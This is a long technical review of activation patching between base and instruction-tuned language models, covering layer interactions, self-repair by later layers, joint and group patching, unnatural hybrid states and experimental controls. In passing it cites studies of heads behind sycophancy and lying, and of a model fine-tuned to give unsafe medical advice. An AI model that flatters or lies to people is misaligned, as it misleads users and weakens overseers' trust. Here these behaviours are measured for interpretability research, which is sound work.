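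Zhou also used crosscoders on the final MLP outputs of Llama, Mistral and Qwen3 to look for individual features behind the interaction. Removing the 200 most influential features reduced the final layers' share of the interaction by 26–48%. Copying those features' activations from the all-tuned run into the run with base state and tuned late layers restored 0.49 logits, about 8% of what was missing, so most of the mechanism remains unidentified.

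Laubrock's stitched models allow the same calculation for Apertus, between the base model and its supervised fine-tune, with the boundary after layer 8. The scores are d′ for telling AI texts from human ones:

| Texts | Both base | Base state, tuned late layers | Tuned state, base late layers | Both tuned | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook summaries | 0.43 | 0.59 | −0.50 | −0.04 | 0.30 |
| Chat messages | −0.23 | −0.27 | −0.31 | −0.73 | −0.38 |

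On the chat messages, tuned early layers alone lowered d′ by 0.08 and tuned late layers alone by 0.04, but together they lowered it by 0.50. Because tuning lowered the score here, a negative C means the two changes reinforce each other. On the summaries, the tuned early layers caused the whole loss and the tuned late layers undid part of it. The values of C are rough, since Laubrock gives 95% intervals of about ±0.2 for each hybrid on the summaries. Still, the dependence between early and late layers can differ considerably from one text to another, even with the same two checkpoints, cut layer and question.

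### One base model, several kinds of training

Comparing descendants of a single base model shows whether any further training would produce a positive C. Zhou compared five descendants of Llama 3.1 8B on instruction and formatting prompts. One is OpenMath2, a model fine-tuned on mathematics. The others are general assistants, namely Meta's Instruct model and three successive checkpoints of Tulu 3:

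| Descendant | E_base | E_tuned | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | 1.41 | 1.05 | −0.36 |
| Tulu 3, supervised fine-tuning | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| Meta's Instruct model | 1.02 | 2.07 | 1.05 |
| Tulu 3, after preference training | 1.07 | 2.20 | 1.13 |
| Tulu 3, final | 1.04 | 2.41 | 1.37 |

OpenMath2 differs from the assistants even on maths prompts, so the lack of mathematics in the earlier prompts cannot be the only reason for the difference. On maths prompts, its late layers added 3.43 logits on the base model's state and 3.28 on its own, giving a C of −0.15, which is indistinguishable from zero. The assistants averaged 1.67 on maths prompts. OpenMath2's late layers therefore have a large effect that barely depends on its earlier tuning. Zhou suggests that the base model's state already contains much of the relevant mathematics, whereas an assistant's early layers first have to register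 what kind of response the prompt calls for.

The contrast is less reliable over longer text. When Zhou scored eight-token continuations on maths prompts, OpenMath2's C was −4.67 with its own output head but +1.81 with the base model's.

Zhou also continued Llama's pretraining on code and on biomedical text, using LoRA. On the main prompts, C was −0.002 for the code model and 0.018 for the biomedical model, which Zhou takes as evidence that further training does not automatically create the interaction. These controls are weak because training improved the models' prediction loss in their own domains by less than 5%, and such small changes to both halves of a network would give a tiny C in any case. The biomedical model's C was 0.28 on biomedical prompts, where the model had changed more. OpenMath2 is a more persuasive comparison because its late layers clearly did change. It does not isolate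 a cause, though, since OpenMath2 and Tulu differ in their training prompts, answers and amount of training, any of which could affect C.

The interaction grew most during preference training. On the tokens where the base and final Tulu models first disagree, C reached 29% of its final value after supervised fine-tuning and 84% after preference training. For OLMo 2, the figures were 40% and 85%. Laubrock, by contrast, found that authorship judgments in OLMo 2 changed almost entirely during supervised fine-tuning. The stage that most changes one behaviour therefore need not be the stage that most increases late layers' dependence on early ones.

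### What else could make C positive

Choosing positions where the models disagree probably inflates the estimate. The gap between the unpatched models is the sum of three terms: the effect of the tuned state alone, the effect of the tuned late layers alone, and C. These average 2.552, 0.759 and 1.680, for a total of 4.991. Selecting disagreements favours positions where the sum is large, and therefore where each term is large. If the three terms varied independently and equally around zero, this selection would give each of them a third of the gap. C's share is 34%, so its size alone doesn't rule out a selection effect. OpenMath2 is again better evidence against that explanation, because Zhou selected its positions in the same way and its C was not positive.

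In the four smaller pairs, C fell from 1.79 at the first disagreement to 1.01 at random later ones, the 56% figure mentioned earlier. Zhou also let one model write 4, 8 or 16 tokens and tested the disagreements at those points, where C was about 1.5 whichever model had written the text. These checks show that the first disagreement is not a unique case, but they can't remove the selection effect because every position tested is still a disagreement.

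Another possibility is that the tuned late layers simply amplify whatever preference the state already holds. Suppose they multiply the score that the base late layers would give by some factor k greater than 1. Then

C = (k − 1) × [Y(tuned, base) − Y(base, base)]

which is positive whenever the tuned state raises the score. Tuned models do tend to give more extreme scores. In Laubrock's study, the standard deviation of the answer score among texts of the same class was 0.21–0.53 in the base models and 0.61–2.89 in the post-trained ones. Amplification makes a prediction that can be checked, however. Y(base, base) is normally negative, because the base model prefers its own token, so amplifying it would make E_base negative. On the main prompts E_base was positive, and amplification can't be the whole story. On the factual and reasoning prompts E_base was negative, and there it fits rather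 well.

Mixed runs might also be damaged. If both of them lost all preference between the two tokens, their scores would be 0 and C would equal Y(tuned, tuned) + Y(base, base). With scores of 3.5 and −1.5, that gives a C of 2 from damage alone. Two of Zhou's checks bear on this:

- Moving the state gradually from the base model's to the tuned model's increased the effect smoothly, with no sudden break.
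- Patches of the same size with scrambled coordinates and signs produced 31% as much interaction as the real ones.

The smooth increase makes severe damage unlikely. The result for scrambled patches is more mixed than Zhou's summary implies, because a fair part of C could come from the size of the disturbance rather than its content.

### From one token to a whole answer

C describes a choice between two tokens at one position, in models that read plain text without a chat template. That choice can affect the rest of the response. Zhou forced each Llama descendant to begin with either its own preferred token or the base model's, then let it finish. On reasoning prompts with a checkable answer, starting with its own token rather than the base model's raised the success rate by 16 percentage points. The gains were 4 points on safety prompts and a borderline 3 points on formatting prompts.

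No hybrid generated any of those answers. The experiment measures how the token affects the answer, and the four-run design measures how the layers affect the token, but multiplying the two effects would not predict how a hybrid behaves over 200 tokens. Each new token changes the state that the late layers receive, so the interaction could grow, fade or reverse.

Written text is another way to cross two models over a longer stretch. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, had three post-trained checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B write out their reasoning on addition problems and gave each one's reasoning to the others to finish. Reasoning from the final checkpoint improved accuracy in all three, and the three did about equally well when given the same reasoning. There was therefore little sign that a checkpoint needed reasoning from its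 own stage of training. This does not contradict Zhou, since checkpoints can share a written language while differing in their internal states, and none of these three was a base model.

### What "the change is in the late layers" can mean

The phrase is usually false as a literal statement about weights, because instruction tuning changes nearly every weight tensor. Whether it is true of effects depends on what the rest of the network is doing. When the base model's lower layers are switched to their tuned versions first, the late layers contribute the remaining 2.439 logits, or 49% of the gap, compared with 0.759 logits, or 15%, when the late layers are switched first.

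A large E_tuned supports the claim that the late layers matter in the tuned model as it stands. A large E_base supports the stronger claim that their new behaviour works without tuned state, as it does in OpenMath2 on maths prompts. On average across Zhou's five pairs, the lower layers contributed more than the late layers regardless of which were switched first, so a large value of either measure is not evidence that the lower layers contributed little. C depends on both halves together, so it cannot be divided between them. Zhou recommends reporting a late-layer effect after both base and tuned states. This takes two more runs per prompt and would have shown that the 0.986 logits from the late MLPs depended almost entirely on tuned state.

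## How later layers hide the effect of a patch

Patching one component changes the input to every later layer. The outputs of those layers change in response and can offset part of the patch's effect. Researchers call this compensation, or self-repair. Because of it, patching components one at a time can badly underestimate how much the model relies on a component.

### Direct and total effects

The direct effect of a patch is the change it makes to the score through the residual stream alone, while every later component keeps its old output. The total effect is the change once the later layers have recomputed:

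total effect = direct effect + reaction of later layers

Later layers compensate for a patch when their reaction has the opposite sign to the patch's direct effect. Suppose that patching one attention layer's activations from the base model into the tuned model directly lowers the tuned model's preference for refusing by 1.0 logit, and later layers restore 0.7. The total effect is −1.0 + 0.7 = −0.3. A sweep that patches one layer at a time and ranks layers by the size of the total effect would therefore place this layer below one with a direct effect of −0.4 and no reaction from later layers.

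Later layers can react to a patch without compensating for it. Many early components write nothing that the output head can use and affect the answer only through later components, so their direct effect is near zero and nearly all of their effect comes from the reaction. Compensation and this kind of reaction can also occur together. For example, later layers might lose 1.5 logits that depended on the patched layer and restore 1.2 by other means, for a net reaction of only −0.3.

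Two different arrangements can produce the numbers in the example. In both, component A adds 1.0 to the score. In one, a backup adds nothing while A's signal is present but adds 0.7 when it is missing. In the other, a counterweight subtracts 70% of whatever A adds.

| Score | Nothing removed | A removed | A removed, partner frozen | Partner removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with a backup | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
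| A with a counterweight | 0.3 | 0.0 | −0.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

In both rows, removing A has a direct effect of −1.0 and a total effect of −0.3. The 0.3 understates what A does in an ordinary run if a backup makes up the difference, but it is A's net contribution if a counterweight does, because the counterweight cancels the other 0.7 in ordinary runs too.

### Evidence from single models, 2022 to 2024

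The first well-documented case comes from the GPT-2 small prompts mentioned earlier, in which John gives a drink to Mary. In 2022, *Interpretability in the Wild* described "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the output, and backup heads that take over when an experimenter disables the name movers. Gong, Lu and colleagues later measured this effect in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026). Disabling the three main name movers lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the direct contribution of eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing the backups at their original outputs lowered the lead by a further 0.57 logits.

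In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named the phenomenon after the monster that grows new heads. They tested a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output at the last token with that layer's output on other prompts, then measured how much every later layer contributed to the logit of the model's top answer. When they disabled attention layer 18 on one prompt, layer 20 contributed much more than before.

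In Chinchilla, a later attention layer often increased its contribution, and late MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's logit lowered it less. Across the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logits. Earlier work on GPT-2 had suggested that backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, but Chinchilla compensated even though its developers had trained it without dropout.

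Disabling a whole layer is a drastic intervention, and factual recall is a narrow task. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) instead disabled single attention heads on general text, using a million tokens for several of their models. They found compensation in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied widely from token to token. For some heads, the direct effect barely predicted the total effect. On some tokens, later components restored more than the head had contributed, so disabling the head improved the prediction. Because compensation varies this much, an experimenter can't correct a sweep by dividing every result by a fixed factor such as 0.3.

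A few neurons that normally oppose the head's signal produced some of the compensation. In Llama-7B, the most active of these offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined, although the neuron's layer has 11,008 neurons. The neurons responsible changed with the prompt. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of tokens, so there is no short, fixed list of neurons to freeze.

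### The part that comes from normalization

Part of the reaction requires no later layer at all. Before computing logits, the model divides the final residual stream r by a scale S, which is proportional to its length. Leaving out constants, and folding the normalization weights into the output row w, a token's logit is

s = w · r / S

A patch adds Δ to the residual stream and changes the scale to S′, so the new logit is

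s′ = w · (r + Δ) / S′

With the old scale, the direct effect is d = w · Δ / S. Subtracting s from s′ gives

s′ − s = (S/S′ − 1) · s + (S/S′) · d

If the patch shortens the residual stream, S/S′ is above 1 and normalization scales up everything left in the stream. For example, with a logit of 12, a direct effect of −1.0 and a ratio of 1.03, the logit changes by 0.03 × 12 − 1.03 = −0.67, so normalization alone has restored about a third of a logit.

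Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of an attention head's direct effect on average across many layers. They treat this figure as rough. The average includes only the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect, and they limited the offset share for each token to between 0 and 100% because the raw values were often extreme.

The formula also works for a logit difference, with the difference in place of s. Differences are usually smaller than logits, so normalization restores less of the effect. With a difference of 3 in the example above, the change is 0.09 − 1.03 = −0.94, and normalization restores only 0.06. How much the stream shortens depends on the replacement. For one head in Pythia-160M, the ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of those tokens when the replacement came from another prompt, and on all of them when it was a vector of zeros. A cross-model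 patch inserts another real activation, so it may change the scale less than zeros would. Recording S and S′ for each patch measures the change directly and takes almost no extra work.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

More recent work suggests that much of the opposition is present without any intervention. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) summarizes 2025 work by Patrawala and others, who found that each layer partly cancels the previous layer's output. This cancellation grows with the size of that output and develops during training.

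The most relevant measurements for tuned models come from Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They asked instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the verdict. They moved these neurons in steps from their value on one statement to their value on a matched statement with the opposite answer, and measured the contribution of selected later components at each step.

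Of 81 later components, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the size of the step. Of those, 52 counteracted the step and 16 passed the signal on. A backup that switches on when the signal disappears should instead stay flat and then rise. The split between 52 and 16 is weak evidence about the whole network, because Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. Where they checked, normalization explained at most 4.5% of the reaction.

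They argue that this explains self-repair in general, but one true-or-false task is not enough evidence for that claim. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found both processes in Pythia-410M. The experimenters removed, one at a time, ten heads that retrieve information from the prompt. As they did so, the backups' net contribution rose, and heads that normally suppress copying almost stopped suppressing it.

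Ahmad and colleagues also repeated their experiment on the base models. The same components compensated before and after instruction tuning, so tuning did not create the mechanism. For three families they report how much of the lost verdict the components restored:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 11–13% | 6–9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22–27% | 9–10% |
| Mistral 7B | 24–25% | 8–11% |

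The base models' shares are higher largely because these models had less to restore. In Mistral, the base model's verdict was about a seventh as strong as the tuned model's, and its components restored less in absolute terms. These shares are far below the 70% in Chinchilla, but they cover only selected components, so the difference doesn't show that newer models compensate less.

### From one model to two

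All of these patches stayed within one model, so their implications for patches between models are inferred. In base-into-tuned patching, the tuned model's later layers may rebuild what the patch removed, so the experimenter would underestimate the patched component's effect. In tuned-into-base patching, the base model's later layers may dampen what the patch added, so a tuned signal would look too weak to produce the behaviour.

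Backups and counterweights should affect the two patching directions differently. A backup that responds only to a missing signal would mainly hide the effect of base-into-tuned patches. A counterweight that opposes a signal in proportion to its strength would distort the measured effect in both directions, because it should weaken when the signal is removed and strengthen when it is added. Measuring direct and total effects in both directions would test this.

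The two recipients also have different later weights. One counterweight neuron in Mistral shifted further in the tuned model than in the base model. If tuning often strengthens counterweights, the base model will counteract a tuned signal less than the tuned model does, and the hybrid could overshoot the tuned model. This is a guess, but it might explain some of Laubrock's hybrids that scored outside their parents' range.

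Compensation is probably a bigger problem for narrow patches than for broad ones. After a patch to one head, later layers can still use the tuned signal from other heads and token positions. A full residual-stream patch at every position leaves them only the base model's state. Zhou's results for such patches are consistent with this, since base-into-tuned patches had a larger effect on average than tuned-into-base ones, and rebuilding the tuned signal would produce the opposite.

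### Other reasons for a small effect

A small total effect is weak evidence of compensation, because three other causes can produce the same result:

| Cause | Direct effect in logits | Outputs of other components | Effect of patching the right partner as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation by a backup | Large | Change to offset the patch | More than the sum of the two single effects |
| Redundancy that was active all along | Often small | Partner unchanged | More than the sum |
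| Saturated metric | Can be large | No offsetting change needed | More than the sum on the metric, but not in logits |
| Irrelevant component | None | Unchanged | Nothing extra |

When both components of an OR circuit are active, the effect of patching one can be hidden without any repair, because the second component does exactly what it did before the patch. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, studied small models trained on tasks such as sorting a sequence. Disabling a group of early components together did 14 times as much damage as expected from disabling each one alone, which Ye attributes to redundancy. A joint patch alone can't distinguish redundancy from a backup. The experimenter also has to check whether the second component's output changes when only the first is patched.

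Attention can partly hide the effect of a patch. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that attention weights must add up to 1, so lowering one token's score gives more weight to the others. If two tokens hold the same information and each has a weight of 0.45, removing one raises the other's weight to 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.82, so the total weight on that information only falls from 0.90 to 0.82. This could matter for chat templates, where several tokens may carry similar signals from tuning.

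Saturation is easier to rule out, because the logit difference still shows the full effect.

### Freezing the later layers

Comparing direct and total effects takes four steps:

1. Run the recipient without a patch. Save the output of every later component and the final normalization scale.
2. Patch the chosen component and let everything after it recompute. The change in the score is the total effect.
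3. Patch it again, but overwrite all later outputs and the scale with the saved values. The change is now the direct effect.
4. If the two differ, repeat step 3 and let one group recompute at a time: the attention layers, the MLP layers or the scale. This shows which group produces the reaction.

Step 3 needs no extra run for a component at the last token position. If the donor's component writes c_D and the recipient's writes c_R, the direct effect on the logit difference between tokens a and b is

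(w_a − w_b) · (c_D − c_R) / S

where w_a and w_b are the recipient's output rows and S is its unpatched scale.

This comparison is useless for earlier positions. McGrath and colleagues note that only attention can carry information from one position to another, so a patch to a template token in the middle of the prompt has no direct effect. Freezing every later component would block the whole signal. The experimenter can instead freeze only the suspected backups and leave the heads that normally read the token free, which is a form of path patching.

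### Patching pairs and groups

Freezing reveals that something reacts. Joint patches can show which components stand in for each other. If E(A) is the total effect of patching A, and E(A, B) the effect of patching both, their interaction is

I(A, B) = E(A, B) − E(A) − E(B)

For the backup in the first table, this is −1.0 − (−0.3) − 0 = −0.7. The counterweight has the same value, −0.3 − (−0.3) − 0.7 = −0.7. The experimenter therefore needs the single effects to tell them apart, since removing the backup alone doesn't change the score, while removing the counterweight alone raises it.

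Testing pairs can also miss a backup. If the backup responds only when two name movers are both missing, it shows no pairwise interaction with either of them. Testing every combination would find it, but n components have 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs of layers, 4,960 triples and about 4.3 billion subsets in all, and each needs a patched run on every prompt.

Group patching has the clearest advantage when damage is spread over many components. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) disabled 54 sets of attention heads and tested the models on 15 items. The median score fell from 8.5 correct answers to 4. Restoring all the disabled heads raised it to 8, while restoring the best single head among those tested raised it only to 5.5.

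Bigoulaeva and colleagues provide a case where insertions reinforce each other. They patched within one OLMo 2 checkpoint at a time, inserting the end-of-instruction state into a filler token before the question. When the question was whether an animal can fly, inserting the states from both layers 3 and 7 of a 1-billion-parameter model raised the answer's rank much more than inserting either one alone.

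The second insertion overwrites the first at that token, so the layer-3 state can matter only through what attention carries from it to the question's tokens before layer 7. Inserting both states probably helps because heads at different depths need different versions of the instruction, but the recipient's own layers may also distort a state inserted only once. The metric also contributes to the effect. Bigoulaeva and colleagues mainly used reciprocal rank, which is 1 for the top token, 0.5 for the second, and so on. Moving a token from rank 100 to 10 adds 0.09, while moving it from 10 to 1 adds 0.9, so two equally useful patches can look superadditive. But they saw the same pattern in the logits of the 7-billion-parameter models, so the use of rank can't explain all of it.

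### Measuring effects after other patches

A cheaper alternative to testing every subset is to patch a chosen set first and then sweep over everything else. With S now standing for that set, the effect of B given S is

E(B | S) = E(S and B) − E(S)

Gong and colleagues prove that the difference between E(B | S) and E(B) equals the sum of all interactions that link B to members of S, whether in pairs, triples or larger groups. For S = {A₁, A₂}, it is

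I(A₁, B) + I(A₂, B) + I(A₁, A₂, B)

The sweep needs two runs per candidate, plus two reference runs that all candidates share. It gives only the sum, not the separate terms, which is enough to find a backup but not to explain what triggers it.

In the GPT-2 name task, they disabled the three name movers and ranked the remaining heads by how much their effects grew in size. A known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead disabled other trios of heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%. Since the damage was similar, the ranking depends on which heads are disabled. Freezing the normalization raised the original 94% to 98%, so rescaling had been adding noise rather than creating the result.

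Tracking the change in each head's direct effect on the two names reached 97%. This may be enough when the experimenter already has a good pair of tokens to compare. Results were weaker outside this task. The ranking agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests across four kinds of head, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

With two models, S could be a set of heads in the tuned model that have already been patched with their base-model values. Patching base values into each remaining head in turn would then reveal any that have become more important.

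### Searching for sets

A greedy search builds a set one component at a time and keeps each addition only if the whole set improves. One exploratory experiment used this method on a version of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct that a narrow fine-tune had trained to give bad medical advice. The donor was the original instruct model, so the experiment did not involve a pretrained model. The search had four stages:

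1. Start with 1,008 units (784 attention heads and 224 slices of MLP layers) and keep the 200 whose weights the fine-tune changed most.
2. Patch each of those alone and keep the ones that clearly raise the score on multiple-choice medical questions.
3. Check the survivors on unrelated science questions, to catch units that work by damaging the model.
4. Add the remaining units one at a time, as long as the medical score improves and the science score stays within a limit.

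It ended with 17 attention heads in layers 12 to 19. A language model then rated answers to 36 new medical questions without knowing which system had written them:

| System | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| With 17 heads patched | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| With three safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| Original instruct model | 30 | 5 | 1 |

Three examples in the prompt achieved most of the improvement without patching any activations, but left more unsafe answers than the patch did. The patching result shows that a moderate number of heads can account for most of the difference, at least for one light fine-tune and one random seed. It doesn't show compensation, because seventeen heads with small, independent effects could produce the same table. Detecting an interaction would require comparing their joint effect with the sum of their single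 effects. The search would also tend to miss backups, because stage 2 discards every unit that has no effect alone.

Li and colleagues addressed that weakness in their August 2026 search for safety neurons in ten vision-language models by repeating the search. Working within one model at a time, they replaced each candidate neuron's activation with its average on safe requests. They kept a neuron if this lowered the probability of refusing by clearly more than it did for 300 control neurons. They then held all the neurons found so far at their safe averages and ran the search again, for three rounds in total.

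The final sets ranged from 48 to 130 neurons, and the first round found only 38–78% of each. For Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the three rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons. For the reasoning version of Qwen3.5 9B, they found 50, 55 and 25, so a single round would have missed most of the set. Holding the complete sets at their safe averages lowered refusal rates on held-out requests by 9–33 percentage points.

Li and colleagues interpret the neurons from later rounds as backups. Some probably are, but between rounds the procedure also removes confirmed neurons from the candidate list, ranks the rest again and tests a limited number of them against new controls. A neuron could therefore pass in round two because it moved up the list, even if it became no more important. Measuring each neuron's effect both before and after silencing the first set, as Gong and colleagues do with heads, would distinguish backups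 from neurons that only moved up the list.

### Are frozen hybrids too artificial to trust?

Freezing later layers creates a state that no prompt would produce, because the patched component's output changes while later layers keep the outputs they had without the patch. In a cross-model experiment, the state is already unusual because the run combines two sets of weights, and freezing makes it more so. Rushing and Nanda raise a version of this concern about disabling components in general. They suggest that some self-repair may be a side effect of putting a model into states that did not occur in training, as the normalization effect seems to be.

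The concern applies less to the direct effect than to partial freezing. At the last position, the direct effect is exact arithmetic on the residual stream and doesn't rely on any layer responding sensibly to a strange input. Splitting the total effect into two parts also doesn't require treating the frozen run as a prediction of what the model would write, which would be a mistake. With partial freezing, however, the components that remain free have to process a mixed state.

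Zhou patched in gradual steps to check mixed runs for damage, and the same method can serve as a check here if the experimenter records the reaction at each step. Ahmad and colleagues found that the reaction was nearly linear within the range of natural activations and levelled off when they pushed the neurons further. A reaction that grows in proportion to the patch from the first small step is unlikely to be an artefact of an extreme state, but one that appears only near the full patch is more suspect.

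## Controls against artefacts, and one published localization examined

A patch can move the output in the expected direction for reasons unrelated to how either model normally works. Most of the evidence on this comes from patching within one model. Hybrid runs have the same problems, and they also pass the donor's states to upper layers of the recipient that were never trained on them.

### States that neither model produces

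Patching part of a state can create an unnatural state even when both runs are ordinary. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves this with a simple case. Suppose a model's natural states fill a circle of radius r around zero. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. A patch that takes the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the circle. Almost any shape has the same problem. Patching one neuron or head between two models also mixes coordinates in this way. A full residual-stream patch keeps the donor's state whole, but only the donor's upper layers normally receive such a state.

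The states can also differ in length. Each layer normalizes the residual stream before reading it, so a donor state twice as long looks the same to the recipient's next layer. But that layer then adds an output of normal size to a stream that is twice as long. If h is a state of normal length and u is everything the later layers add, the output head reads

Norm(2h + u) = Norm(h + u/2)

and the recipient's later layers count for half as much as usual. Rescaling the donor's state to the recipient's length and repeating the patch would show whether this matters. Zhou's alignment test, described earlier, deals with rotation.

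An unnatural state is harmless if its unnatural features don't affect later layers. It is a problem if it activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a computation that never happens on natural inputs. They built a small three-unit circuit that outputs "class A" whenever any unit is active. Natural class-A inputs activate unit 1 or unit 2, and no natural input activates unit 3. They took two class-B states and added the average difference between the classes to each. The circuit classified both as A, one through unit 1 and the other through unit 3 alone. An experimenter who checked only the output would count both as successes.

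Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim. How a patch produces a behaviour matters a great deal if the claim is about how the tuned model produces that behaviour, but not if the claim is only that the patch is enough to produce it.

### The subspace illusion

The risk is greatest when researchers search for a direction to patch. In distributed alignment search (DAS), they train a direction so that swapping the activation along it, and nothing else, gives the output they want. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how such a search can mislead, using a tiny network that copies its input x to its output y:

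h = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The first hidden unit, h₁, varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second, h₂, is always 0, but changing it would change the output. The third, h₃, carries the input to the output. If we run the network on 1 and patch in the state from a run on 5, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, the hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching h₃ would also give 5, but this patch left h₃ unchanged. It turned a difference in h₁, which has no effect on the output, into a change in h₂ that never occurs in a normal run.

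MLP layers have plenty of room for this. Each one in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues tested for the problem on the prompts in which John gives something to Mary. They trained directions that should make the model act as if the two names had appeared in the other order, and so choose the wrong name. The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the right name's lead in logits. Above 100%, the wrong name leads on average.

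| What the patch replaced | MLP layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation along the trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same, without the part that later weights ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect came from a part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself, and patching the whole layer slightly favoured the correct name. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, so finding one is poor evidence that training put it there.

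### The published reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They think these directions reflect how networks distribute information.

They argue that the test would reject even h₃ in the toy network. Without the part that the output ignores, h₃ becomes (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8. But that vector is shorter than 1, whereas Makelov and colleagues patch along directions of length 1. They state in a footnote to their reply that rescaling the vector would make the loss larger, but rescaling removes the loss, and the output becomes 5. However, the rescaled test also accepts the misleading direction. The toy output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer, so the example can't show whether the test works.

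Wu and colleagues' other objections are stronger. The MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream direction, and they read this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in the original paper that several components may contribute to the same task, so one that moves the logits halfway matters even if it rarely changes the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticize a second experiment, on factual recall, for training each direction on a single pair of facts and testing it on the same pair. That criticism seems fair, though the experiment with names used separate test prompts.

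Both groups agree that this MLP layer carries little information about the order of the names. That matters more for experimental design than the terminology does, because the trained direction alone would have suggested the opposite. A study that trains a direction to make a base model refuse should therefore also patch the whole component and repeat the search with random weights.

### Unnatural states are hard to detect by distance

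An obvious safeguard is to measure how far a patched state lies from natural ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested this safeguard by planting hidden pathways in four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5 7B. The pathways stayed inactive on all the ordinary test prompts, and Liu and Chen could switch them off to see which patches relied on them.

On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures did worse than chance at separating successes that relied on a planted pathway from genuine ones, with an AUC of 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is chance. The misleading patches tended to be closer to natural states. Directions trained with the planted pathways present relied on them in 81–100% of their successes on this task when the pathways pushed individual neurons outside their usual range or used newly added neurons.

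Ordinary patches in the unmodified models fared better. Liu and Chen forced each later neuron back into the range it shows in natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. No successful patch of a whole residual-stream state depended on out-of-range neurons. However, the test detected at most 2.6% of the cases that relied on planted pathways whose neurons all stayed within their normal ranges.

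These patches were all within one model. The test would be awkward to apply to hybrids because it needs natural runs with the same answer, and a base model that never refuses has no natural runs that end in refusal.

### What each control rules out

| Control | Explanation it tests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the recipient's own state back in | Faulty code for saving and inserting states | Swapped model labels |
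| Add a random vector as long as the real change | Any disturbance of that size would do | Real changes have structure that random ones lack |
| Patch random components of similar size | Any equally influential components would do | Components can match in size and still differ in their usual role |
| Use the donor's state from another prompt | The effect has nothing to do with this prompt | A general change in behaviour may be real |
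| Rotate or rescale the donor's states | The models use different coordinates | A mismatch in a few directions |
| Read what the hybrid writes | The patch has damaged the model | Fluent text can come from an abnormal pathway |
| Mix the two states gradually | The effect comes from a sudden breakdown | Abnormal pathways that respond smoothly |

*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026), a single-model study, uses the first two controls together. The random vector has to match the size of the real change, because a smaller one is not a valid control.

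The size of a component's output weights can also affect how much disabling it changes the result. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) examines heads that contribute to both sycophancy and lying, again within single models. In Mistral 7B, disabling 24 of these heads moved the logit difference by 0.45. Disabling 24 random heads moved it by 0.01, but disabling random heads with equally large output weights moved it by 0.31. The gap between chosen and matched heads was much larger in Gemma 2 2B, where the chosen heads moved the logit difference by 3.91 and the matched ones by 0.61.

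*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) tests whether an effect depends on the prompt by substituting activations from a different test item, and repeats this 50 times. In every model, the correct item's activations had a larger effect than any of the substitutes. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) keeps the rule that the prompt demonstrates but changes all the example tokens, so any remaining effect must come from something the two prompts share.

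The choice of substitute prompt matters when patching a tuned model's state into its base model. Suppose the tuned model's state on one dangerous request makes the base model refuse. If its state on a different dangerous request works equally well, the patch may carry a general signal to refuse. If its state on a request for a recipe also works, the patch has a broader effect, perhaps imposing an assistant's style or simply damaging the base model's output. Reading the answers should show which.

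Gradual mixing replaces the recipient's state h_R with

h_α = (1 − α)h_R + αh_D

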